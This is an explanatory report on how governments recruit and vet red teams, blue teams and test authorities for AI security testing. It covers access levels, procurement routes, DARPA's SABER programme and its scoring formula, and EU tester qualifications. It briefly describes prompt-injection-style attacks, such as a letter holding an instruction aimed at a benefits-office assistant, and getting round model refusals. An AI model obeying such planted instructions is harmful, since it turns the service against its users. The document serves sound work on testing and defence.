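# How governments choose red and blue teams for AI security testing

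## Red teams, blue teams and the government's part in a test

In red teaming, a group plays the adversary against a plan, an organisation or a technical system so that the owner can fix its weaknesses before a real adversary finds them. Governments now red-team both the AI systems that their own departments and armed forces run and the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell. Much of the work goes to outside bodies such as defence contractors, specialist security firms, universities and non-profit research centres. A government therefore has to choose its attackers, and often its defenders too, and the choice affects how useful the test results are.

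In 2025 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traced the terms "red team" and "blue team" to American war games, in which blue teams fought enemy red teams. Computer security specialists adopted the terms and AI testers took them from computer security, though the terms lost some precision along the way.

### The roles

A red team plays the adversary and tries to make a system fail. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as an authorised group that aims to improve security by demonstrating the effects of a successful attack and showing which defences work.

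In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, "blue team" can mean either a group that defends its own systems against mock attackers or a group of reviewers who inspect a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before any red team arrives. The first meaning is the useful one for AI. It covers both the company that supplies the system and the office that operates it, since both can change how well the system resists attack.

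A test also needs a referee. NIST's *White Team* entry describes a neutral group that helps set the rules and the measures of success, scores the teams, settles problems and reports the results. "Test authority" is a plainer name for this role, and it also covers control over what the red team may see and interact with.

The system under test is whatever the red team attacks. In a government benefits office, for example, a caseworker might type a question into an AI assistant, which uses a language model to search the case files and incoming letters and draft a reply. The system under test could be the language model alone, or the model together with its files, log-ins and mail connection. CSET pointed out that a test of the model alone will miss failures that arise from its links to other services. In this example, the supplier and the office's technical staff form the blue team, a hired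 group forms the red team, and a central government unit might act as test authority. A firm that holds two of these roles can face the three kinds of conflict of interest that procurement law recognises.

### Four ways to test one assistant

The office could order a penetration test. NIST's *penetration testing* entry repeatedly describes assessors trying to get round a system's security features, usually under specific constraints. Assessors testing the assistant might look for a path from the chat window to files that the user has no right to open. Time, resources and skills limit such a test, according to the control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. At a 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a former penetration tester then at Google DeepMind, contrasted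 penetration testing's established rules on whom to tell about a flaw, and when, with the ad hoc handling of flaws in AI.

A red team exercise has a wider scope. According to the NIST text that ATO Pathways reproduces, it examines how well the organisation defends itself, and the attackers may use emails, telephone calls and conversation as well as software. In the benefits office, the exercise might start with a letter that contains an instruction meant for the assistant. The red team would then learn whether the assistant acts on it, whether a caseworker notices, and whether the technical staff respond.

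In AI work, however, people often use "red teaming" more narrowly. A 2023 US executive order, which the Trump administration later revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found that the dominant method is prompting, in which testers type inputs, or have software generate them, until the model produces something it should not. Practitioners from older kinds of red teaming often told them that this leaves out lessons from other fields. Because the term is used loosely, a government that requests "red teaming" may attract both people who can coax a chatbot into bad answers and people who can break into a ministry, and few groups are good at both.

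A benchmark evaluation uses a fixed set of inputs and a fixed scoring rule. The office might send the assistant 500 prepared requests for private data and count the refusals, then do the same with a rival product and compare the results. A red team can instead adapt to the particular system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as its main advantage over benchmarks. Red-team results are less consistent, however, because the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of rounds can all change what it finds.

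An audit covers the organisation as well as its software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. To check the supplier's claim that the assistant never keeps case data, an auditor would read the logs and contracts and interview staff. Red team findings might be part of the evidence, but an auditor could fail a supplier even if no one had managed to break its assistant.

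### The government's own systems and other people's models

In the first of two different situations, the government tests something it owns or plans to field, such as the benefits assistant or a military drone with AI-based navigation. It can write testing rights into the purchase contract, supply the hardware and decide who attends. The drone's testers need to know its sensors and radio links, the conditions it will fly in and how its crew will use it. They may also need security clearances. DARPA, the US defence research agency, recruited testers for this kind of military AI through its SABER programme.

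In the other situation, a company owns the system, a general-purpose model with millions of users, and the government wants to know whether it endangers the public. Testers check whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a chemical weapon or break into a network, and how well its safeguards (the training and filters meant to prevent such help) work. They want a version without safeguards when measuring abilities, because refusals would hide what the model can do, and they need chemists, biologists or professional hackers to judge the answers. Testing the safeguards requires the version the public will get and people skilled at getting round refusals.

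In the United States, this second kind of testing is largely the job of CAISSI, a small centre inside NIST formerly called the AI Safety Institute and CAISI. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

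This arrangement depends on goodwill and a small staff. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August, Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that the White House had finalized a separate set of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. The White House had still not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Outside organizations that want to take part therefore have little information to guide them.

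### What the testers can see

How deep a test can go depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- With outside use only (black-box access), testers send inputs and read outputs. They can find dangerous behaviour this way, but they can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so the result leans heavily on their technique.
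- A partial view (grey-box access) adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Testers may also train the model further on data of their own, which can bring out abilities that ordinary use leaves hidden.
- With a full view (white-box access), testers can read and change the model's internal states and inspect its safety filters directly. This can expose dangerous abilities that testing through inputs and outputs misses entirely.

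Researchers disagree about what counts as black-box or grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues class access to the model's written-out reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. It is better for a test agreement to list the items testers will receive than to use one of these labels.

Deeper access narrows the field of candidates, partly because far more people can write clever prompts than can interpret a model's internal states. Testers must also be trusted, because even a partial view may let them work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who serve several developers could carry know-how from one to another. The protections they suggest include work on the developer's premises, expiring accounts, non-disclosure agreements and personnel screening. A university group with the skill for white-box work may lack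 a secure room to do it in, and a cleared contractor that has one may lack the skill.

Charnock and colleagues judge that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests, so short testing periods favour candidates who arrive with finished tools. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

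### Routes of engagement

An agency can bring in an outside tester (called a "performer" in US research jargon) in several ways, which differ in who pays and how closely the agency can direct the work.

- In an open research call, known in the United States as a broad agency announcement, the agency describes a problem and judges proposals on merit, not against a fixed specification. The winners then sign an agreement, which may take one of the forms below.
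- Under an ordinary contract, the agency specifies the testing it wants and pays for it. The firm that signs is the prime contractor, and any subcontractors work for that firm.
- An other transaction is a flexible US agreement for research or prototypes that lies outside most ordinary procurement rules. It can suit firms that have never sold to a government.
- Under a cooperative research agreement (CRADA), a US federal laboratory and an outside party do research jointly, and the laboratory does not pay its partner. The similarly named "cooperative agreement" is a funded award, close to a grant, in which the agency takes a substantial part in the work.
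- A grant pays for research with a public purpose, often at a university, and gives the agency less control than a contract would.
- In a prize contest, the agency publishes a task and its rules and pays whoever does best.
- Under an unpaid voluntary agreement, the parties cooperate without a purchase. CAISSI's agreements with developers are the leading US example.

### Why a short list of findings is hard to read

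Whichever route the buyer takes, it can't tell from a short report alone whether the system is secure or the red team was too weak to find its flaws.

Suppose the benefits assistant has 20 flaws that an attacker could use, and the red team reports 2. The team's detection rate, meaning the share of existing flaws that it finds, was 10%. But the office cannot calculate that figure, because it does not know about the 20. It knows about the 2. If it can reproduce them, it can be sure that at least two flaws existed, and it can repair them. About the rest it can say nothing without an independent estimate of the detection rate, as the same report of 2 fits very different systems:

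| If the team finds this share of flaws | 2 findings suggest a total of about | Flaws still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 10 | 8 |
| 10% | 20 | 18 |
| 5% | 40 | 38 |

Luck makes the report even harder to interpret. If a team has a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 flaws, independently of the others, it will report exactly 2 about 29% of the time. A much better team, with a 50% chance per flaw, will report exactly 2 about 38% of the time on a system with only 4 flaws. A report of 2 flaws therefore barely helps the office tell these two situations apart. About one time in eight, the weaker team would find nothing, and the office would receive a clean report on a system with 20 flaws.

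Tests of real products have the same ambiguity. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated red-teaming services against 10 working AI applications, using 46 attack scenarios, and independently checked whether each attack had broken a security rule. The services succeeded in between 21.0% and 25.4% of tests, and together they broke 18 of the 46 scenarios. These figures are not detection rates, because nobody has shown that all 46 scenarios were breakable. A buyer who had hired all four services would not know whether the other 28 were secure or could have been broken by a more capable service.

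A better attacker can overturn a reassuring result. In *ASTRA* (2025), a research team attacked the same group of blue teams in two rounds, improving its system in between. Its success rate against one defender that had looked resilient rose from 22% to over 90%. Unless that defender had become weaker, the first figure reflected the attackers' limitations more than the strength of the defence.

A government choosing a red team needs to know how each candidate performs on systems already known to be weak and on systems already known to be sound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), written at a security vendor's research lab, shows why counting the systems a team breaks is not enough. Suppose a team's procedure draws harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt then has a probability of 90% if the model is safe and 10%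 if it is unsafe, so it multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. On Kaur's figures, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence, if the task were to tell a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so half as often. But if the procedure also succeeds against 90% of safe models, a failed attempt is no evidence either way, however high the success rate in the team's bid.

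## An open call in practice: how DARPA recruited an AI red team

In January 2025, DARPA began recruiting a red team to attack the AI that military ground vehicles and drones use to navigate and carry out missions. Few candidates, if any, could have pointed to results on systems already known to be weak or sound. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explained that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on such systems in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings. Nobody knew how well the attacks would work in real operations.

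DARPA could not ask bidders for a certificate either. The programme manager, US Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that no organisation in the Department of Defense had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and using AI red teams.

SABER is DARPA's 24-month attempt to build an AI red team from scratch. The programme hires specialists in different kinds of attack, combines them into one team and measures whether their tools make the team more effective. The attacks are of four broad types: changes to the physical surroundings, inputs designed to mislead an AI model, computer intrusion, and electronic warfare (interference with sensors and radio signals). The targets use AI that interprets sensor data, not the generative AI behind chatbots.

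### Three teams, with one open to bidders

DARPA set out the structure in a broad agency announcement, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). It has three teams:

- **Research performers** develop the attack techniques and tools. DARPA chose them by competition. It planned several awards for developers of particular kinds of attack and a single award for an integrator, which would combine everyone's tools into one toolkit.
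- **Blue teams** supply the vehicles and drones and support the experiments. They come from existing DARPA and other government research projects, and DARPA would not consider bids for this role.
- **The government team** plans, runs and scores the exercises. Its members may come from government-sponsored research centres, national laboratories and government offices.

However, the test authority is also part of the red team. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the research performers and the government team together form the red team. The performers supply the tools and help on site, while the government team carries out the attacks, leads the writing of attack procedures and measures the damage. Combining these roles matters less in a research programme, where no supplier passes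 or fails, than it would in a test that decided whether the army bought a particular drone. In that kind of test, someone outside the red team should measure the results.

DARPA did not name the blue teams in the call. One bidder's question assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, an earlier DARPA off-road driving project, and DARPA answered without correcting the assumption. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), that project produced driving software that can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, and soldiers used it for reconnaissance in a live exercise in November 2025. Drawing on existing projects gives the red team working machines without another competition. But the tests will then cover systems DARPA already had, which may be easier or harder to attack than the ones the armed forces eventually buy.

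The blue teams' role is also limited. DARPA told bidders that making the systems more robust was outside the programme's scope, although the red team would share its findings with the blue teams.

### From first notice to signed contracts

The recruitment took about a year:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | DARPA publishes an advance notice |
| 12 March 2025 | DARPA publishes the call and holds a proposers' day |
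| 31 March 2025 | Deadline for optional abstracts and for questions |
| 3 June 2025 | Deadline for full proposals, originally 6 May |
| 1 February 2026 | The Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems contracts begin |

The advance notice, *Future Program* (2025), gave firms six weeks to prepare. It described the two jobs on offer, attack development and integration, and said the red team would test systems the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA also issued a request for information about existing testing tools, and later told bidders that the request was directly related to SABER.

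At the proposers' day, officials explained the security and contracting rules, Bastian presented the programme, and the agenda included an hour for informal team-building. DARPA then emailed the list of attendees to everyone who had registered. This especially helps small specialists, since a firm with one good technique may not know which large contractors need it.

Bidders next had 19 days to submit an abstract, a short outline of the proposal. This step was optional, but DARPA strongly encouraged it because a full proposal is expensive to write. DARPA replied in writing to every abstract that met the format rules, either encouraging or discouraging a full proposal and giving a brief technical reason. A discouraged bidder could still submit a full proposal, and DARPA promised to judge it regardless of the earlier reply. Bastian was "blown away by the amount of interest" in the abstracts,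 according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*.

The later steps ran late. HigherGov's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, records that DARPA moved the proposal deadline back by four weeks. DARPA had told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts began three months later, eight months after the proposals came in.

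Taking a year to recruit a red team is tolerable when the team will test vehicles that take several years to reach the field. It would be too slow for testing a company's new general-purpose model before release, when outside evaluators may have only days or weeks, so a government has to recruit those testers in advance.

### Who could bid

The security conditions narrowed the field before DARPA read a word about anyone's technical ideas. DARPA required the following:

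- The prime contractor had to be a US organisation able to receive, process and store information classified as SECRET. Foreign organisations could not take part at all.
- At least three of its key managers had to be US citizens who already held final SECRET clearances, and the bid had to show that enough of the technical staff held them too.
- The bidder needed a plan for getting enough of the team's sites cleared to hold SECRET material within 90 days of the award. It also had to show that it could get a computer system accredited for SECRET work in the same period.

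A newcomer could hardly meet these conditions in time. When a bidder asked whether DARPA would sponsor the clearance for storing secret data, DARPA replied that the prime contractor would need to be able to store such data before the award. Another bidder pointed out that approval of a new secure facility can take more than six months. A young company with good attack techniques but no cleared premises could realistically take part only as a subcontractor to a firm with cleared premises.

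Individuals faced similar limits. The principal investigator, who leads the research, was to be a US citizen with a clearance. Everyone at the exercises needed clearance at SECRET level or above, but permanent residents without citizenship could do some of the unclassified research. One bidder asked about using a crowd of remote testers, with only a cleared subset on site. DARPA answered that on-site work would make this "tough".

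DARPA had no quotas for universities or industry and told bidders it would judge proposals only on quality, but its conditions were harder on universities. Researchers must get DARPA's approval before they publish anything from the programme, and universities must keep any foreign students they use away from the classified parts. A department with strong research might reasonably decide not to bid if it depends on publications and foreign students.

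Government-sponsored research centres could win a SABER research award only by exception. DARPA does not normally let a contractor advise the agency while also working as a technical performer, and it applies this conflict rule to these centres and to the national laboratories. DARPA instead invited interested centres to discuss joining the government team. This kept some of the most experienced testers available to run the exercises but removed them from the competition.

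### Limits on bidding for several roles

A prime contractor could bid to develop attacks or to integrate the toolkit, but not both. This made it less likely that the integrator would judge how well its own attack tools fitted the kit.

DARPA's call allowed a subcontractor to join only one prime contractor's bid, but its later answers to bidders let subcontractors appear in several bids, provided that each worked under only one prime after the awards. The looser rule suits subcontractors with rare skills, which would otherwise have to guess which prime would win. It also means that several bids may have relied on the same few experts, so the number of bids may overstate how much choice DARPA had.

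DARPA discouraged prime contractors from also appearing as subcontractors in other bids, but did not forbid it. It treated any group with its own government registration number as a separate entity, even within a larger company. Each entity could lead only one proposal, so a corporation with several registered divisions could submit more proposals than a small firm with one registration. Any agency that copies these limits should decide whether they apply to the registered unit or to the whole company.

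### How DARPA judged the proposals

DARPA ranked its three criteria but published no numerical weights. In descending order of importance, they were:

1. **Scientific and technical merit.** The approach had to be innovative and feasible, the team had to have suitable expertise, and the proposal had to identify the main technical risks.
2. **Contribution to DARPA's mission.** Bidders had to show that they could pass the technology on to the military, industry or other researchers. DARPA also considered whether the bidder's terms on intellectual property would get in the way.
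3. **Realism of cost and schedule.** The costs had to match the work.

DARPA ranked price last among its criteria and did not seek the lowest bid. It warned that too much emphasis on cost could lead bidders to propose low-risk ideas and staff the work with junior people. It also fixed the range for the contractor's fee at 8.6% to 9.6% in most contracts, which left one less item to negotiate.

DARPA wanted attack developers with practical experience of attacking AI with limited access to it, since many academic attacks assume full access. It also looked for a specialised technology, a team able to work with the integrator, and a written scenario of how the technique would be used in the field. Applicants had to use the scenario to justify the technique's effect, cost and speed, the three quantities in the programme's score. DARPA wanted an integrator with experience of deploying AI in the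 real world and connecting software not designed to work together.

Bidders repeatedly asked whether they should cover every type of attack. DARPA answered that it wanted depth and quality in each area and gave no extra credit to "one-stop-shop" proposals. A team that offered only computer intrusion "would definitely be competitive", because DARPA would combine the winning teams itself. DARPA was less encouraging to the many firms that mainly test chatbots, saying that experience of red-teaming language models was likely to have "some relevance".

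Buying skills separately lets an agency choose the best specialist in each field. But someone then has to combine their work, and DARPA could do this only because it had a paid integrator and a government team with technical staff. A ministry with neither might do better with one contractor for the whole job, even if some of its specialists are weaker.

DARPA judged candidates on their experience and written plans and did not ask them to attack a sample system, so it measures the team's performance only after hiring it. A field trial with vehicles would have been expensive for 51 bidders, but DARPA could have cheaply tested them on a few image-recognition models, some with planted flaws and some without. The results would have given it at least a rough idea of how often each candidate finds real weaknesses and how often it reports ones that don't exist.

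### The winners

Three research performers are publicly known. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a contract worth up to $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin, and HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists one worth up to $3,888,370 for a unit of BAE Systems in New Hampshire. Both contracts run from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. In May 2026 the research software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award. Its team includes Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems.

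Both contract records list 51 bids. Because the figures match, they probably count all the proposals under the call, for both attack development and integration. If so, the three known winners account for about 6% of the proposals. The true success rate may be higher, because some awards may not be public. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that more contracts might follow, and Kitware's announcement came three months later. No further winner had been publicly named by early December 2026.

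The three awards total about $12.6 million, or a little over $6 million a year. HigherGov estimates that the Lockheed Martin contract pays for an average of 11 full-time staff and the BAE contract for 9, so both are small teams inside very large companies.

The two contracts on record are cost-plus-fixed-fee, meaning DARPA reimburses the firm's allowable costs and adds a set fee. According to the official notice, copied in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), the research was too uncertain to estimate a fixed price accurately. This form of payment also gives the firm no direct reason to report more or fewer flaws than it found, though it doesn't reward the firm for finding a particularly serious one.

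It is hard to tell which skills DARPA bought. Kitware leads work on physical-world attacks, which suggests that its award was for attack development. The records for Lockheed Martin and BAE do not show which job each firm won, and the integrator's identity is not public. All three known prime contractors are established companies, and two of them also build military systems, which raises the question of whether system builders should serve as attackers. The clearance conditions would favour such firms, but three firms are too few to show that the conditions decided the result. Universities and start-ups may be working as subcontractors, although HigherGov lists no subcontracts for either contract.

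### The exercises

The winners take part in two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to stop drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The attacks must work through the AI. Taking over a vehicle's steering by ordinary hacking, for instance, does not count, because the military already has established ways to test for that.

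Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the government team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. The performers' tools are used from the second experiment onwards.

In the call, DARPA offered the attackers no passwords, no model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and no preinstalled back doors. It later told bidders that it would vary the access from white-box to black-box, with a still more restricted level it calls hidden-box. Comparing these levels would be useful to other governments, because if attackers did almost as well with little access as with full access, a cheaper test that exposes fewer secrets might be good enough.

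The contracts started in February 2026, so under the published schedule the baseline experiment would fall in June 2026 and the next two in August and November. The ground exercise would finish in February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. No results were public by early December 2026. Outsiders may not see many later either, because the programme operates at SECRET level and DARPA controls publication.

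### How the effectiveness score works

DARPA will judge progress with a single number for the red team's effectiveness:

score = 1 / (wP·P + wT·T + wC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle that slows from 20 to 16 kilometres an hour has a P of 0.8. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost. DARPA rescales both to lie between 0 and 1. The weights wP, wT and wC express how much each quantity matters in the exercise, and they add up to 1. Damaging, fast and cheap attacks make the bottom of the fraction small and the score high. The lowest possible score is 1.

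Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, and the baseline attack has P = 0.8, T = 0.6 and C = 0.4. The denominator is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.65, so the score is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54.

DARPA wants the score to rise by 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline in the three later experiments. If time and cost stay the same, the attacks have to become much more damaging:

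| Experiment | Target | Score needed | P needed | Speed of a vehicle that normally does 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Baseline | 1.54 | 0.80 | 16.0 km/h |
| Month 3 | 10% higher | 1.69 | 0.68 | 13.6 km/h |
| Month 6 | 20% higher | 1.85 | 0.58 | 11.7 km/h |
| Month 9 | 40% higher | 2.15 | 0.43 | 8.6 km/h |

The team could also reach the final target without doing more damage, by keeping P at 0.8 and cutting T and C from a combined 1.0 to about 0.26. DARPA intended the score to allow such trade-offs, and a cheap attack that an enemy can repeat every day may well be more dangerous than an expensive one that works once. But a reader who sees only "40% more effective" would not know whether the attacks did more damage.

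### Where the score can mislead

An attack that has no effect on the vehicle can still score well if it is free and instant. P is then 1, T and C are both 0, and the weights above give a score of 1 / 0.5 = 2.0. That is 30% better than the baseline attack, which slowed the vehicle by a fifth, and it beats the targets for months three and six.

Bastian's slides contain a possible remedy, a "feasible region" marked on a graph of performance, time and cost, but they give no figures for its boundary. DARPA might use the region to exclude attacks that do too little damage, but a weak limit would not be enough. If DARPA required only a 10% loss of performance, a free and instant attack that just met the requirement would score 2.22, above even the final target. The region might instead exclude attacks that are impossibly fast or cheap. This would rule out the zeros in the example but would still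 allow quick, cheap attacks with little effect. A sound boundary needs both a substantial minimum for damage and realistic limits on time and cost.

Giving performance more weight would also help. In this example, with time and cost weighted equally, the useless attack scores below the baseline only if performance's weight exceeds about 0.71. DARPA has not published its weights and may change them between the two exercises to suit the different systems. If it does, the ground vehicle's scores will not be directly comparable with the drone's.

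The slides are also unclear about how to calculate P for drones. In the call, P is performance under attack divided by normal performance, so a drone that completes 90% of its missions normally and 45% under attack has a P of 0.5. One chart in the slides instead uses the mission failure rate under attack as the numerator. The same drone would then have a P of 55 / 90, or 0.61, and a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the score. This is probably a labelling error, since the definition beside the chart agrees with the call. The slides also describe the inverse of the score as a stand-in for security risk, but the inverse is highest when attacks are slow, costly and ineffective, and the risk is therefore lowest.

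Even a correctly calculated rise could have several causes. By month nine the red team will have attacked the same type of vehicle in three earlier experiments, and it may do better because it knows the vehicle. The research team in *ASTRA* also did far better in its second round, after improving its system. To separate the value of the new tools from the value of practice, the government team could repeat the baseline attacks at the end of the exercise, but the published schedule includes no such repeat. The scores also depend on the baseline, because DARPA will decide how to rescale time and cost after seeing the first results. A six-hour attack has a T of 0.6 if the longest time allowed is 10 hours, but 0.3 if it is 20 hours.

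The score also leaves out the flaws the team misses. A team that finds one devastating attack and overlooks 19 others can score as high as a team that finds all 20, although the second team's report would be far more useful to whoever has to repair the vehicle.

Finally, DARPA told bidders that the score covers the research performers and the government team together, and it acknowledged in the call that the score measures the government team more directly. DARPA therefore could not tell from a 40% rise whether the improvement came from the tools from Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems or Kitware, or from the government's own operators. To learn which contractor to hire again, it would have to run the attacks with one contractor's tools removed at a time, or record separately what each tool achieved.

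## What qualifies an organisation to test

DARPA used security conditions to narrow the field of candidates for SABER's attackers, then chose among them by their experience and written plans. A government recruiting testers for any AI system has to check six things: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, trustworthy staff and owners, safe handling of models and findings, the ability to deliver on time, and freedom from conflicts of interest. The most detailed written rules on these points cover banks rather than AI.

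### How the EU vets testers of banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law on the computer security of financial firms. It requires the most important firms to let a red team attack their live systems, imitating the criminals or states most likely to target them. Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, which reproduces the law's text, gives the general conditions testers must meet. They must be "of the highest suitability and reputability" and have expertise in penetration testing, red teaming and intelligence on attackers. They must also hold accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct, and provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of testing.

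The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) turns these conditions into numbers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) repeats them and adds practical advice from the European Central Bank's own red-teaming framework, on which the regulation draws. An outside red team must meet these minimums:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
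| Staff | A manager with 5 years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and two more testers with 2 years each |
| Track record | Five references for the firm, and at least five past assignments among the team's members |
| Insurance | Professional indemnity cover that includes misconduct and negligence |
| Separation | No defensive work by the same firm, at the same time, for the bank or its technology suppliers |
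| Clean-up | Removal of back doors and malware, and secure deletion of captured passwords |
| Forbidden acts | Among others, attacking systems outside the agreed scope and disclosing results without permission |

The bank picks the testers, but it must not sign the contract if the test manager, an official at the supervising authority, finds that they do not meet the requirements. The test manager gives no commercial advice. A government could similarly have the office buying the test choose among candidates and a separate unit decide who is eligible.

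A bank may hire testers who miss some of the thresholds in exceptional circumstances, provided it takes measures against the added risk and records them. This exception probably exists because qualified testers are scarce. In its comments on the draft rules, AFME, a trade body for European banks, said that cyber expertise was "limited and hard-sought" and raised concerns about the supply of external testers. The drafters then revised the requirements to allow different kinds of past experience and more flexibility, according to the Commission's explanatory text on the Austrian Parliament's website.

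The rules are weaker on how often firms must use outside testers. Firms that may use their own staff as attackers need external testers only for every third test. According to FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, firms classed as critical should expect a test every three years. At that rate, a firm doing the minimum would face outside attackers once every nine years. The ECB recommends changing providers for every test, because a new team brings different methods.

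Much of this, including the references, insurance and clean-up duties, would suit AI testing with little change, but the five-year rule would not. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so in December 2026 hardly anyone has spent five years attacking chatbots. A buyer who insisted on five years would find very few candidates, or would have to accept managers who gained their experience on ordinary networks.

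### Military networks and general-purpose models

The US military's scheme also comes from computer security. Before a cyber red team may attack defence networks, the National Security Agency evaluates and certifies it, and US Cyber Command accredits it. The scheme vets the whole team, which is closer to what a buyer needs than one member's certificate. In early 2025 AI had no equivalent, as Bastian told SABER's bidders.

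The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was written for AI from the start. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. For evaluation teams in general, the code gives indicative qualifications, any one of which can count:

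- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- a published or widely used evaluation method of the person's own design
- three years of applied work in a relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

These thresholds are lower and looser than the ones for banks. The code sets no number of references and no minimum team size, and a researcher with a doctorate could qualify without any experience of breaking into systems. A company may go ahead without qualified evaluators if it looks for them early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

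The European AI Office, which supervises these companies, has also sought its own testers. In 2025 it offered €9.08 million for technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots. Five covered separate risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider social risks. The sixth was for software to test AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Like DARPA, the AI Office chose to buy specialist knowledge field by field. The lots average about €1.5 million each, less than half the value of Lockheed Martin's SABER contract.

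### How a buyer could check each qualification

Buyers usually judge technical skill from references. These are more useful if the buyer asks earlier clients awkward questions, such as whether the client's own staff managed to reproduce the findings and whether serious flaws came to light after the team had left. The ECB also treats a provider's own research and tool-building as a good sign of competence, but a trial provides stronger evidence than references or research and tool-building.

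Subject knowledge needs a separate check, because a skilled hacker may not be able to tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. A buyer could take an AI model's answers to 50 harmless laboratory questions and have specialists introduce errors into half of them. The candidate's experts would mark all 50 independently. Experts who judge answers by fluency will pass many of the wrong ones.

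Testers also need to know the relevant language. The ECB expects them to write their deceptive emails in the bank's language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya's AI safety institute built tasks on fraud and phishing for a joint test of AI agents in 2025 and translated test data into Kiswahili. An institute without Kiswahili speakers would have struggled to judge the results.

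For secret work, a government can check staff and premises through its own clearance system, as DARPA did for SABER. The ECB asks for less, mainly that the provider check testers' backgrounds before hiring them. A US facility clearance review also looks at foreign ownership and influence, but an American AI developer could hold a stake in an American testing firm without raising either concern. Candidates should therefore list their owners, main lenders and largest customers, and report any changes during the contract.

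The ECB tells banks to check how a provider handles secrets by requesting and analysing its internal security policies. It also advises using a code name for the bank while the provider prepares its quotation, since the provider's staff may know someone on the bank's blue team. Information from a test may not be used for any other purpose, and the two sides should agree in advance how the provider will destroy it. An AI buyer can also place a dummy password in the documents it gives candidates and watch whether anyone tries to use it.

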